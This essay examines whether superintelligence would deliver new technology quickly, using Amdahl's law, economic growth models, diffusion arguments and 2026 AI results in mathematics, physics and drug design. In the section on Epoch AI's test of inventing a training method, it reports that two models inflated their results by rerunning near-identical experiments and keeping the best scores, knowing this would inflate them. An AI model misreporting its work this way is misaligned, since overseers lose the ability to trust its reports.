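One participant in a LessWrong debate about nanotechnology proposed a thought experiment to separate the value of thinking from the value of data. In it, 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers are immortal and have perfect memories. They have a billion years and 10^30 computer operations for simulations, but they can't run any useful experiments. The participant was unsure whether the group could design working nanotechnology, but put the chance at perhaps 40% and added that a superintelligence might be more capable than the group.

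A sceptic who runs a company trying to develop Drexler's kind of nanotechnology replied that the team of 10,000 geniuses had no chance at all. If someone held up some fingers behind their back, the team could think for a billion years and still be guessing how many. The sceptic argued that the team's models of molecules would face the same problem, because many published results are wrong and the team could not tell which ones to believe without experiments.

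The finger example assumes what the sceptic needs to prove, since nothing people know helps to determine the number of fingers, whereas a great deal of published chemistry is relevant to nanomachines. The proposer suggested instead that, with every book written by 1900 and plenty of video of the world, the same team could probably reinvent nearly everything people have invented since, often by making things far stronger than necessary. This is plausible for aeroplanes. The books of 1900 contained the wrong figure for air pressure that misled the Wrights, but also better measurements by the American scientist Samuel Langley. A careful reader could have noticed the conflict and designed a wing that would fly whichever figure was right. The sceptic objected that this is hindsight, because everyone now knows aeroplanes are possible, but nobody knows whether nanofactories are.

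The 40% figure is an intuition about what an enormous amount of thought could achieve. Ten thousand people working for a billion years would do 10^13 person-years of work, 50 million times the 200,000 in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. If an optimist gives that team less than an even chance, a system that only just met the definition should have a much smaller one. The team's computing budget would be small by comparison, at under two minutes on an H100 chip per person-year, so it would have to rely on theory far more than simulation.

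Some defenders of Yudkowsky's view accept that what an AI could do depends on how far it exceeds people. One wrote that an AI only slightly smarter than people could not design in one shot what people cannot design by trial and error, but that nobody can be sure what a much greater intelligence could do. Others thought that one-shot design was the wrong thing to argue about. Machine learning already reduces the number of experiments needed in drug development and materials science, and an AI that needed a dozen trials could often run them.

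## How long a new technology takes once the thinking is fast

Even an AI that needs only a dozen trials has to wait for them to finish. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to deliver new technology instantly is assuming that every step between the idea and the finished device, including the trials, will take almost no time.

### The arithmetic of a speed-up

Suppose thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and an AI does the thinking s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Then:

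overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Here, 1 − p is the part of the project's time that stays the same, and p/s is the time the thinking still takes after it speeds up.

A ten-year research programme might consist of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for experiments, deliveries and construction. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the six years shrink to about 22 days and the programme takes about 4.06 years, a speed-up of about 2.5 times. Thinking 1,000 times faster would save only another 20 days, and the programme would still take at least four years however fast the thinking became.

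Running fewer trials would again help more than thinking faster. If the AI chose trials well enough to need only half as many, the waiting would fall to two years and the whole programme would take about 2.06 years.

For the programme to take a week, the overall speed-up would have to be about 520. If thinking and everything else each took half a week, the AI would have to think more than 600 times faster than people, and four years of waiting would have to shrink to three and a half days. That could happen if simulations replaced nearly all the trials, or if all the trials could run at once and each took a day or two. The equipment, materials and permits would also have to be ready at the start. These conditions are realistic for software. They are much less realistic in biology, where human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, and they could not be met for a drug that has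 to be shown to make people live longer.

The formula describes one project, but a society can run many at once. Twenty laboratories that each need four years will produce twenty results in year four, an average of five a year, but the first result still takes four years. Many forecasts of rapid progress are about how many results arrive per decade, while the technology reading is about how long people wait for a particular one.

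### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecast what "powerful AI" could achieve per decade. He described it as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He rejected both the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little.

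Amodei's reasoning borrows from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, more pilots don't help much. He proposed asking in the same way how much extra intelligence helps with a task when other things are scarce, and listed five factors that can limit it:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and machines take time to respond and experiments often build on one another
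- missing data, as in particle physics
- intrinsic complexity, including chaos
- constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

Amodei expected most of these limits to loosen with time, since only the laws of physics are absolute. In the short run an AI has to wait for experiments on mice, but later it might invent a test on cells that replaces them. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader went further and asked how anybody could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of the other bottlenecks.

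He forecast that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He argued that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AIs could pursue them at the same time.

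The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because biologists spent part of those 25 years doing experiments to find out what CRISPR did. In 2007, for example, researchers at a company that makes yoghurt cultures showed that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses. An AI might have suggested the experiment years earlier, but somebody would still have had to grow the bacteria.

Amodei argues that progress would not be 100 times faster because some delays are fixed. A century of biology in one year would require too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both views make sense, despite sounding inconsistent, if parallel work can multiply the number of discoveries without shortening each chain of experiments. A cure that requires eight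 experiments in a row, each lasting at least six months, will take at least four years however many other cures are under way.

Clinical trials can delay a new drug however fast the thinking is. Amodei argued that much of this delay comes from having to test drugs that barely work. His argument has statistical support, because the number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. A standard trial of a drug that improves a measurement by a fifth of the standard deviation among patients needs about 400 people in each group. If the drug were five times as effective, the trial would need about 16. Amodei noted that regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines within nine months, and he thought about a year from start to finish was realistic for a very good drug.

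But a powerful drug can have rare side effects. To be 95% confident that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers need to see about 3,000 patients without a case. Some harms also take years to appear. Amodei's forecast that the human lifespan might double to 150 depended on researchers finding reliable early signs of ageing, so that they would not have to wait for people to grow old. He expected mind uploading to take more than ten years, even with powerful AI.

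In the essay, the 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. Amodei kept the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Lockwood, in online notes on superintelligence, quotes him as suspecting that such AI was "much less than 5 years" away. Amodei added that it might take another one to five years to spread through white-collar jobs. By September, he was predicting that AI could help cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026).

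In November he made a similar forecast in a video for investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) reported that he expected cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness to stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years, and noted that the 2024 timeline had been conditional. He had also been more specific in the essay, where he expected people to prevent Alzheimer's but warned that reversing existing damage might be very difficult and that some rare cancers might persist.

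*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach considered the new timeline impossible. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reported a more specific objection from pharmaceutical executives, that AI cannot bypass drug development, trials and approvals. Amodei had an interest in impressing investors, and drug companies have an interest in how people see their role. But even Amodei's boldest timeline allows several years for the work, so it doesn't support the reading of superintelligence as instant invention.

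### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagined the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours.

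Their argument starts from the growth of research effort. They estimated that the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while the total amount of thinking AI can do was growing at least 25-fold a year. So once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort should start growing far faster than it ever has.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, for two reasons. Researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work, and the easiest discoveries come first, so later ones take more work. In computer chips, for instance, keeping up the historical pace of improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues point out that a data centre might add that many AI researchers within hours by running more copies, though the copies would still have to wait for experiments.

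MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. They set λ, which accounts for duplicated work, at 0.75, and β, which measures how much harder discoveries become, at 2.4. To make progress ten times faster at once, research effort must increase by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Discoveries then also get harder ten times faster, so effort must keep growing by about 40% a year to maintain that pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over a decade. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or roughly 600-fold.

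Their conservative scenario for AI goes far beyond that. It assumes that companies cannot build larger training runs and that AI does not set off a feedback loop by improving its own software. Research effort still grows fivefold each year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. This amounts to more than 300 years of progress under the formula.

This version treats research as pure thinking, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also tried one in which thinking contributes 70% and physical work and equipment 30%. The initial jump in thinking would then have to be almost four times larger. To be safe, they assumed that ten times more thinking would be needed in total, and their conservative scenario still provided far more than enough. They concluded that a century of progress in a decade was more likely than not, even after allowing for experiments and equipment.

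A footnote describes a less favourable model, in which AIs first do all the work they can in parallel and eventually have little left to do but wait. In that model, ten million times more effort makes technology progress only about 13 times faster, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. With that allowance, according to the footnote, the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear". This is the most important qualification in the argument, because the result depends much more on how research works than on how much thinking AI can supply.

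They also argued that progress could average a century across fields without reaching a century in every field. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology might advance so much that the average reached a century even if medicine did not advance at all. This makes their forecast easier to defend but less relevant to the technology reading, because a century of progress in mathematics would not give people a cure for ageing.

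### Weak links

Several economists expect much slower change, because the tasks that are hardest to automate, which Jones (2026) calls "weak links", hold back everything else. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the idea. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks combine like the ingredients of a fixed recipe, so extra flour is useless without eggs. At σ = 1, enough flour can always make up for a shortage of eggs. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share p of the economy, output rises by a factor of:

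(1 ÷ (1 − p))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law with infinitely fast thinking. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain smaller. They estimate that all the mental work a person could do at a computer accounts for about a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by about 18%. The gain would be 50% at σ = 1/2, and output would more than triple at σ = 3/4.

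Much of the disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse comes from σ, which their version with physical work implicitly sets at 1. Suppose thinking grows ten million-fold while the number of laboratories stays the same. If thinking contributes 70% and σ is 1, effective research effort grows about 80,000-fold. If σ is 1/2, it grows only 3.3-fold, and a century of progress would take about 40 years, or longer as discoveries got harder.

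Nobody has measured σ for research done by millions of AIs. Jones and Tonetti rely on evidence from ordinary production and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how well machines and workers replace each other. A low value seems right for the first few years, when AIs would be using laboratories that people have already built. Later, AIs could redesign experiments to need less equipment, as Amodei expects, which would make a higher value more plausible.

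The 18% figure also assumes that AI takes over one fixed set of tasks and then stops. Jones and Tonetti found that most past growth came from machines taking over more tasks and then improving faster than people. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost about 87% of its later productivity growth. The researchers therefore also simulated an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which allow more automation.

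If machines keep improving at their historical rate, this feedback works slowly, and average incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income means the model is no longer realistic. In both cases, growth takes off only when the last weak links disappear.

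These results are preliminary, and the researchers call one of their measurements "heroic" because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with Jones but accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

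Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), examined nine objections to explosive growth and concluded that most were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in such growth was unwarranted.

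Technology could advance quickly even while the economy grew slowly. Farming employed roughly two-fifths of American workers in 1900 and now produces about 1% of the country's output, largely because it became more productive. A cheap pill that stopped ageing would be one of the most important inventions in history, but it might add little to measured output in its first years. Weak links are therefore stronger evidence about how soon a new technology will transform the economy than about how soon somebody will invent it.

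### From invention to ordinary use

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, divides technological progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as a better language model, and innovation turns them into products. In adoption, a person or company decides to use a product, and in diffusion, its use spreads through society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades, because the later stages depend on how fast people and organisations change, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

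Electricity is one example. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not gain much from electric motors until about 40 years later. At first, owners mostly replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings and new skills.

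The formula for speeding up part of a process applies here too. If an invention takes ten years to develop and thirty to spread, cutting development to one year reduces the total from 40 years to 31. To shorten the total much further, a superintelligence would have to speed up the spread as well, perhaps by designing products that fit existing factories or helping companies reorganise.

A new technology can spread quickly when people want it badly and can use it without changing much else. More than half the world's population had received a COVID-19 vaccine within about 13 months of the first approvals in late 2020. Amodei argues that medicine generally spreads well once it works, unlike nuclear power or supersonic flight, which public fears and regulation have held back. But even the vaccines faced fixed delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator's advisers met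 to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because the agency had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. A month's delay adds little to a ten-year programme, but it would be most of the total time if everything else took a week.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for technologies that many people have to choose to use. It applies less to an invention that matters even if only one organisation has it, such as a new weapon or a way to make better AI chips.

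### Multiplying laboratories and robots

The arguments about waiting mostly depend on laboratories, factories and workers staying scarce. AI might also help multiply those, first by directing people and later by controlling robots that build more robots. Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

In its first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how to do it better. *The industrial explosion* estimates that better guidance could make each worker about twice as productive, that better management could triple output, and that the number of manual workers could double as people left office jobs. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. These are rough guesses, and the first assumes that a typical worker is held back mainly by not knowing what to do. That is more often true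 of someone repairing an unfamiliar machine than of someone carrying bricks.

In the next stage, robots do nearly all physical work, including building factories and more robots. At present, a shortage of workers eventually limits how much output can grow by adding machines, and such robots would remove that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years. If three-quarters of them do that while the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

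Such speeds seem possible, judging by real factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in about ten months, although most high-technology plants take one to three years. They also expect robots to become much cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. If humanoid robots followed the same pattern, producing a billion a year would cut their price by about 97.5%.

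AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a faster estimate by a different method. It uses official US tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce itself, and finds that physical output would double roughly every year. Because the tables describe today's industries, they are a better guide to how an automated version of the present economy might grow than to how long automating it would take.

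Forethought expects growth in robot production to be slower than the intelligence explosion that precedes it, because building a robot takes longer than copying a program. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. But robot production could speed up as it grew. According to the paper, the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled.

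That range makes a big difference. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If the growth rate doubles each time the number of robots doubles, the doublings take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on, which add up to two years. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, the total is ten years. Mathematically, the number of robots is then infinite, but in reality some shortage would slow the growth first. One commenter on the Forethought article pointed out that a factory running on solar power cannot copy itself until its panels have collected enough energy to make the copy. Another thought that a superintelligence might learn to cut costs with much less production experience than people need.

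An industrial explosion would be a serious answer to the weak-link argument, because it would remove weak links instead of assuming that thinking can make up for them. Ten times as many laboratories can run ten times as many experiments, but no single experiment would finish sooner. A thousand robot laboratories could start testing a thousand drugs for ageing in mice this year, but they would still have to wait to find out whether the treated mice lived longer.

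### The timescales compared

The forecasts measure different things and start at different times, so they are not direct rivals.

| Forecast | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | Within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of progress in technology overall | In less than ten years, starting soon after AI matches human researchers |
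| AI Frontiers | Physical output doubles | Every year or so, once the economy is fully automated |
| Jones and Tonetti, at the computer industry's pace | The economy grows by almost 10% a year | By 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, at the historical pace | Incomes are 13% above their earlier trend | By 2060 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI's largest economic effects arrive | Over decades |

None of these timescales is instant. Even an economy that doubles every year grows by only about 1.3% in a week, so a superintelligence would have very few new factories a week after it was switched on.

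Several of the forecasts still imply progress far faster than anything in history. The world economy grew by about 5% a year in its best decades, a rate that doubles it in roughly 14 years. China grew by about 10% a year for three decades, partly by adopting technology that other countries already had. An economy that doubled every year would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years. Individual inventions have occasionally come quickly. The United States tested an atomic bomb six and a half years after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission. But that took one of the largest industrial projects of the war, and no country has developed technologies on that scale that quickly in every field at once.

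## What AI had and had not changed by December 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so part of the argument that greater ability leads to new technology could be checked against events. None of the science-fiction inventions on Bostrom's list existed. Whether that counts against the technology reading depends on how able the systems were, in how many fields, and how long people had been using them.

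### Open problems in mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are spread out and arguably the most famous open problem of all.

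The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in July shows why such results could come so quickly. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, which dates from 1939, any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map. Such a determinant guarantees that the map never flattens a small region, but the map might still send two distant points to the same spot, in which case no other map could undo it.

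Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Checking such a counterexample means multiplying out the map's Jacobian determinant to confirm that it is constant, then putting in two different points and seeing that they give the same output. Finding one is much harder. A map in three variables with terms up to degree five has 168 coefficients, and even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^80 maps to try. Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

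Fortune (2026) reported that the result came out on a Sunday afternoon during the football World Cup final, and that mathematicians had verified it by the time Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up the next morning. The work didn't require anyone to build a prototype, order materials or wait for anything to grow.

In early October OpenAI released 372 papers on open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. About 63% of the 372 papers contain full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole exercise cost at most about $4 million.

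Two months earlier, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that language models did not seem to be better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. If they were, he argued, their speed would already have produced much more of a flood of results. The October release looks a lot like that flood. It shows that models are far faster than people at settling questions that somebody has already stated precisely, but not that they are better at every aspect of mathematics, such as choosing which theories to build.

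The effect on everyday technology was close to nothing. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners use to split a signal into its frequencies. The best earlier method took time proportional to n × log n for n samples. Aaronson gives the new rate as n × (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For a billion samples, that would save about one part in three trillion of the running time, before counting any overhead.

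Aaronson has no doubt that some of the ideas will prove useful once mathematicians understand them, but when he wrote, hardly anyone understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. The model proved it using a construction that she called "some alien craziness", and she found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI. People have to know what a new theorem is good for before they can use it, which can delay applications even when the proof is certain. Aaronson mentions that people could leave the understanding to AI as well, which might shorten the delay considerably.

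### Physics calculations

Results in theoretical physics were similar, and they give more evidence about what the systems could not do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem, and a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 without human hints, at an average cost of $2.33 each. The researchers at first marked several of its correct answers wrong because the experts' own solutions contained errors.

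One problem is to calculate how long a particular model of a black hole takes to reach a certain stage in its evolution. A published paper had solved a similar case in a five-dimensional universe, but this problem is set in four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program that handles them carefully where they break down. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker AI systems copied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

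The strongest systems barely needed web search. With it switched off, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still solved 46 problems each, which suggests that they had memorised large parts of the research literature. Optimists about one-shot design have in mind an AI that has memorised most of a field's published knowledge.

But the one problem that no system solved is also relevant to invention. The solver is given a curve and must find an equation that would produce it, reasoning backwards from slightly imprecise data to the underlying law. Chandra and colleagues admit that the problem involves some play on words and that its author had information the solver lacked. One such failure is weak evidence, but the task resembles what experimenters face every day, whereas most of the other 49 problems involve working out the consequences of known laws.

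Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result with a known technique. They note that agents (AI systems that use tools and work through many steps on their own) had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Before calculating anything, a physicist has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is just as interesting. In the team's experience, agents were poor at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems, they dwelt on details that a physicist would find dull. The researchers say these are impressions, not measurements.

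### An attempt to invent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group chose a training technique that humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen the technique to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

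OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment. Its method also made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. The technique devised by Claude Fable 5, the model that had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results by rerunning almost identical experiments and keeping the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If a method does nothing and its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. According to Owen and Bye, the models' own records show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. A proof checker would catch a false result in mathematics at once, but people had to check this work by hand, which used up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

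Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human technique, which they had probably seen in their training data. So the difficulty lay in both coming up with an idea and carrying it out.

The test covers one technique and two models. AI was contributing much more to AI research when people directed it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to this summary, the report found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. The report found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

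These findings are compatible. A project goes twice as fast if AI does half of the work instantly and the other half takes as long as before. *Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 30 November, describes such a division of labour, in which AI agents write code and run experiments while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If AI takes over the people's share too, the speed-up could become much larger. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the agents' failures to a lack of creativity and judgment, and leaves open how quickly better training could overcome it. Even if training does, according to the paper, limits on computing and the need for data from real-world experiments might slow progress.

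### Laboratories and the economy

Many scientists who used AI were already finding that ideas came faster than they could test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing.

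A small increase in the supply of hypotheses can quickly create a backlog. If a laboratory produces ten promising hypotheses a month and can test only ten, and AI raises the supply to twelve while nothing else changes, the laboratory has 24 untested hypotheses after a year. This isn't necessarily a problem, because a laboratory that tests the best ten of 34 ideas may learn more than one that tests the only ten it has. How much more depends on whether anybody, human or AI, can tell in advance which ideas are best. The survey can't show whether they can, because it records what scientists believe about their own work.

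Discovery has also outpaced its effects in software, which needs no laboratory. *Q* (2026), a review of how much discovery has accelerated, finds that databases of known security flaws have been growing much faster than databases of flaws that attackers have exploited. This may be because owners repair many flaws before anyone attacks them, because many of the extra flaws are of little use to attackers, or because the attacks will come later.

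American productivity figures show no sudden change either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is close to the average since the 1940s and at the low end of the range for the previous two years. At 2.1% a year, output per hour would take about 33 years to double.

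The figures are strong evidence that AI had not yet transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence about what it had discovered. The third quarter ended in September, before OpenAI released its 372 papers and before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The figures also measure goods and services that businesses sell, so a proof that is free to download adds nothing to them.

### An AI-designed drug and a robotic laboratory

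Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the best-documented cases of AI-assisted design reaching patients. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to identify a protein that seemed to drive the disease and then to design molecules that would block it. The company chose its candidate in early 2021, after synthesising fewer than 80 molecules over about 18 months.

Testing took much longer. The results of a trial in 71 patients appeared in June 2025. After twelve weeks, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo lost about 20. That is encouraging for such a small trial, but only a larger one could show that the drug reliably helps. The project had lasted nearly six years by the time these results appeared, and it would still have taken more than four years if AI had designed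 the molecule in an afternoon.

Patients took the drug for only twelve weeks of those four years. Much of the rest was spent on animal tests, trials in healthy volunteers, getting permissions, recruiting patients and analysing the data. So the biology of the lung explains only part of the time taken. A better-organised system could probably have saved a good deal of the rest, though not all of it, since some of those steps exist to find harms that nobody knows how to predict.

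Materials can be quicker to test than drugs because they don't need human trials. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that tried to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Machine-learning programs suggested recipes, robots mixed and baked the powders, and other programs interpreted X-ray measurements of the results. The team reported 41 successes in 17 days. Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop then reviewed the measurements and argued that A-Lab had not made any new material. They thought the programs had often mistaken known compounds with disordered atoms for the new, ordered ones they were looking for.

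The AI in both projects was far weaker than the models of 2026, so neither project shows what the 2026 models could design. The projects are better evidence of how long the rest of the process takes. If a model released in November 2026 designed a drug on its first day, and the drug then moved at the pace of rentosertib, the first comparable results would arrive in early 2031. Some inventions may already exist as designs on a computer but not have had time to be put into practice.

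### The claim that superintelligence is already here

Some writers conclude that superintelligence has arrived and that people had expected too much of it. In the Noahpinion post that discusses Chollet, written days after the Jacobian result, Smith says that "AGI", "ASI" or whatever anyone wants to call it "is certainly here". But he observes that most people still live much as they did, commuting, sitting at computers and collecting their pay. Long-distance haulage firms even employ slightly more drivers than a decade ago.

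Smith quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who makes the same claim more bluntly. Sosin suggests that doubters talk to Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to their ten smartest friends, and ask themselves which is smarter. He writes that people were told to expect something that "designs warp drives" and got a tool that is impressive but "somehow, incremental". So Sosin thinks AI has met the ability reading but not the technology reading. Physics may rule out warp drives, so they are a poor example.

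Sosin's explanation is that people know only a few scattered facts about the world and use intelligence to fill in what lies between them. In mathematics, programming and most administrative work, what lies between the facts varies smoothly and answers are easy to check, so a better reasoner does extremely well. He argues that most of what matters comes from complex systems that don't behave like this, and that a smarter reasoner "doesn't produce new facts". The Jacobian counterexample shows that reasoning can reveal something new, so his claim is too strong if it rules that out. But it is right about measurements, such as what a drug does to a lung.

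Smith also quotes the biotechnology writer Ruxandra Teslo, who agrees that the world is "weirdly unchanged" but blames governance and other frictions. She thinks the intelligence exists but institutions are slow to let people use it. Rentosertib fits both explanations. Only patients could supply the missing facts, as Sosin would say, but most of the four years was spent on things other than observing patients on the drug. The two explanations lead to different remedies, because reforming a regulator reduces paperwork and waiting time but cannot make a scarred lung respond faster to treatment.

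Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities, though they still call advanced AI transformative. They call the opposing view, that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks by itself, "technological determinism", and say that many heads of AI companies hold it. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, describes their example of clinical trials, where the useful question is whether people can redesign the trials so that faster discovery reaches patients. Superintelligent systems might do the redesigning, but legislators, regulators and patients would still have to agree to it.

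A third response is that today's AI is too jagged to count as superintelligence, so nobody has yet tested the link between superintelligence and technology. An essay from earlier in 2026, *Superintelligence is already here, today*, tries to answer this in advance by arguing that human intelligence is also jagged compared with that of animals. By its account, chimpanzees have better working memory than people and rabbits are better at telling sounds apart, but nobody thinks this makes people less intelligent than rabbits.

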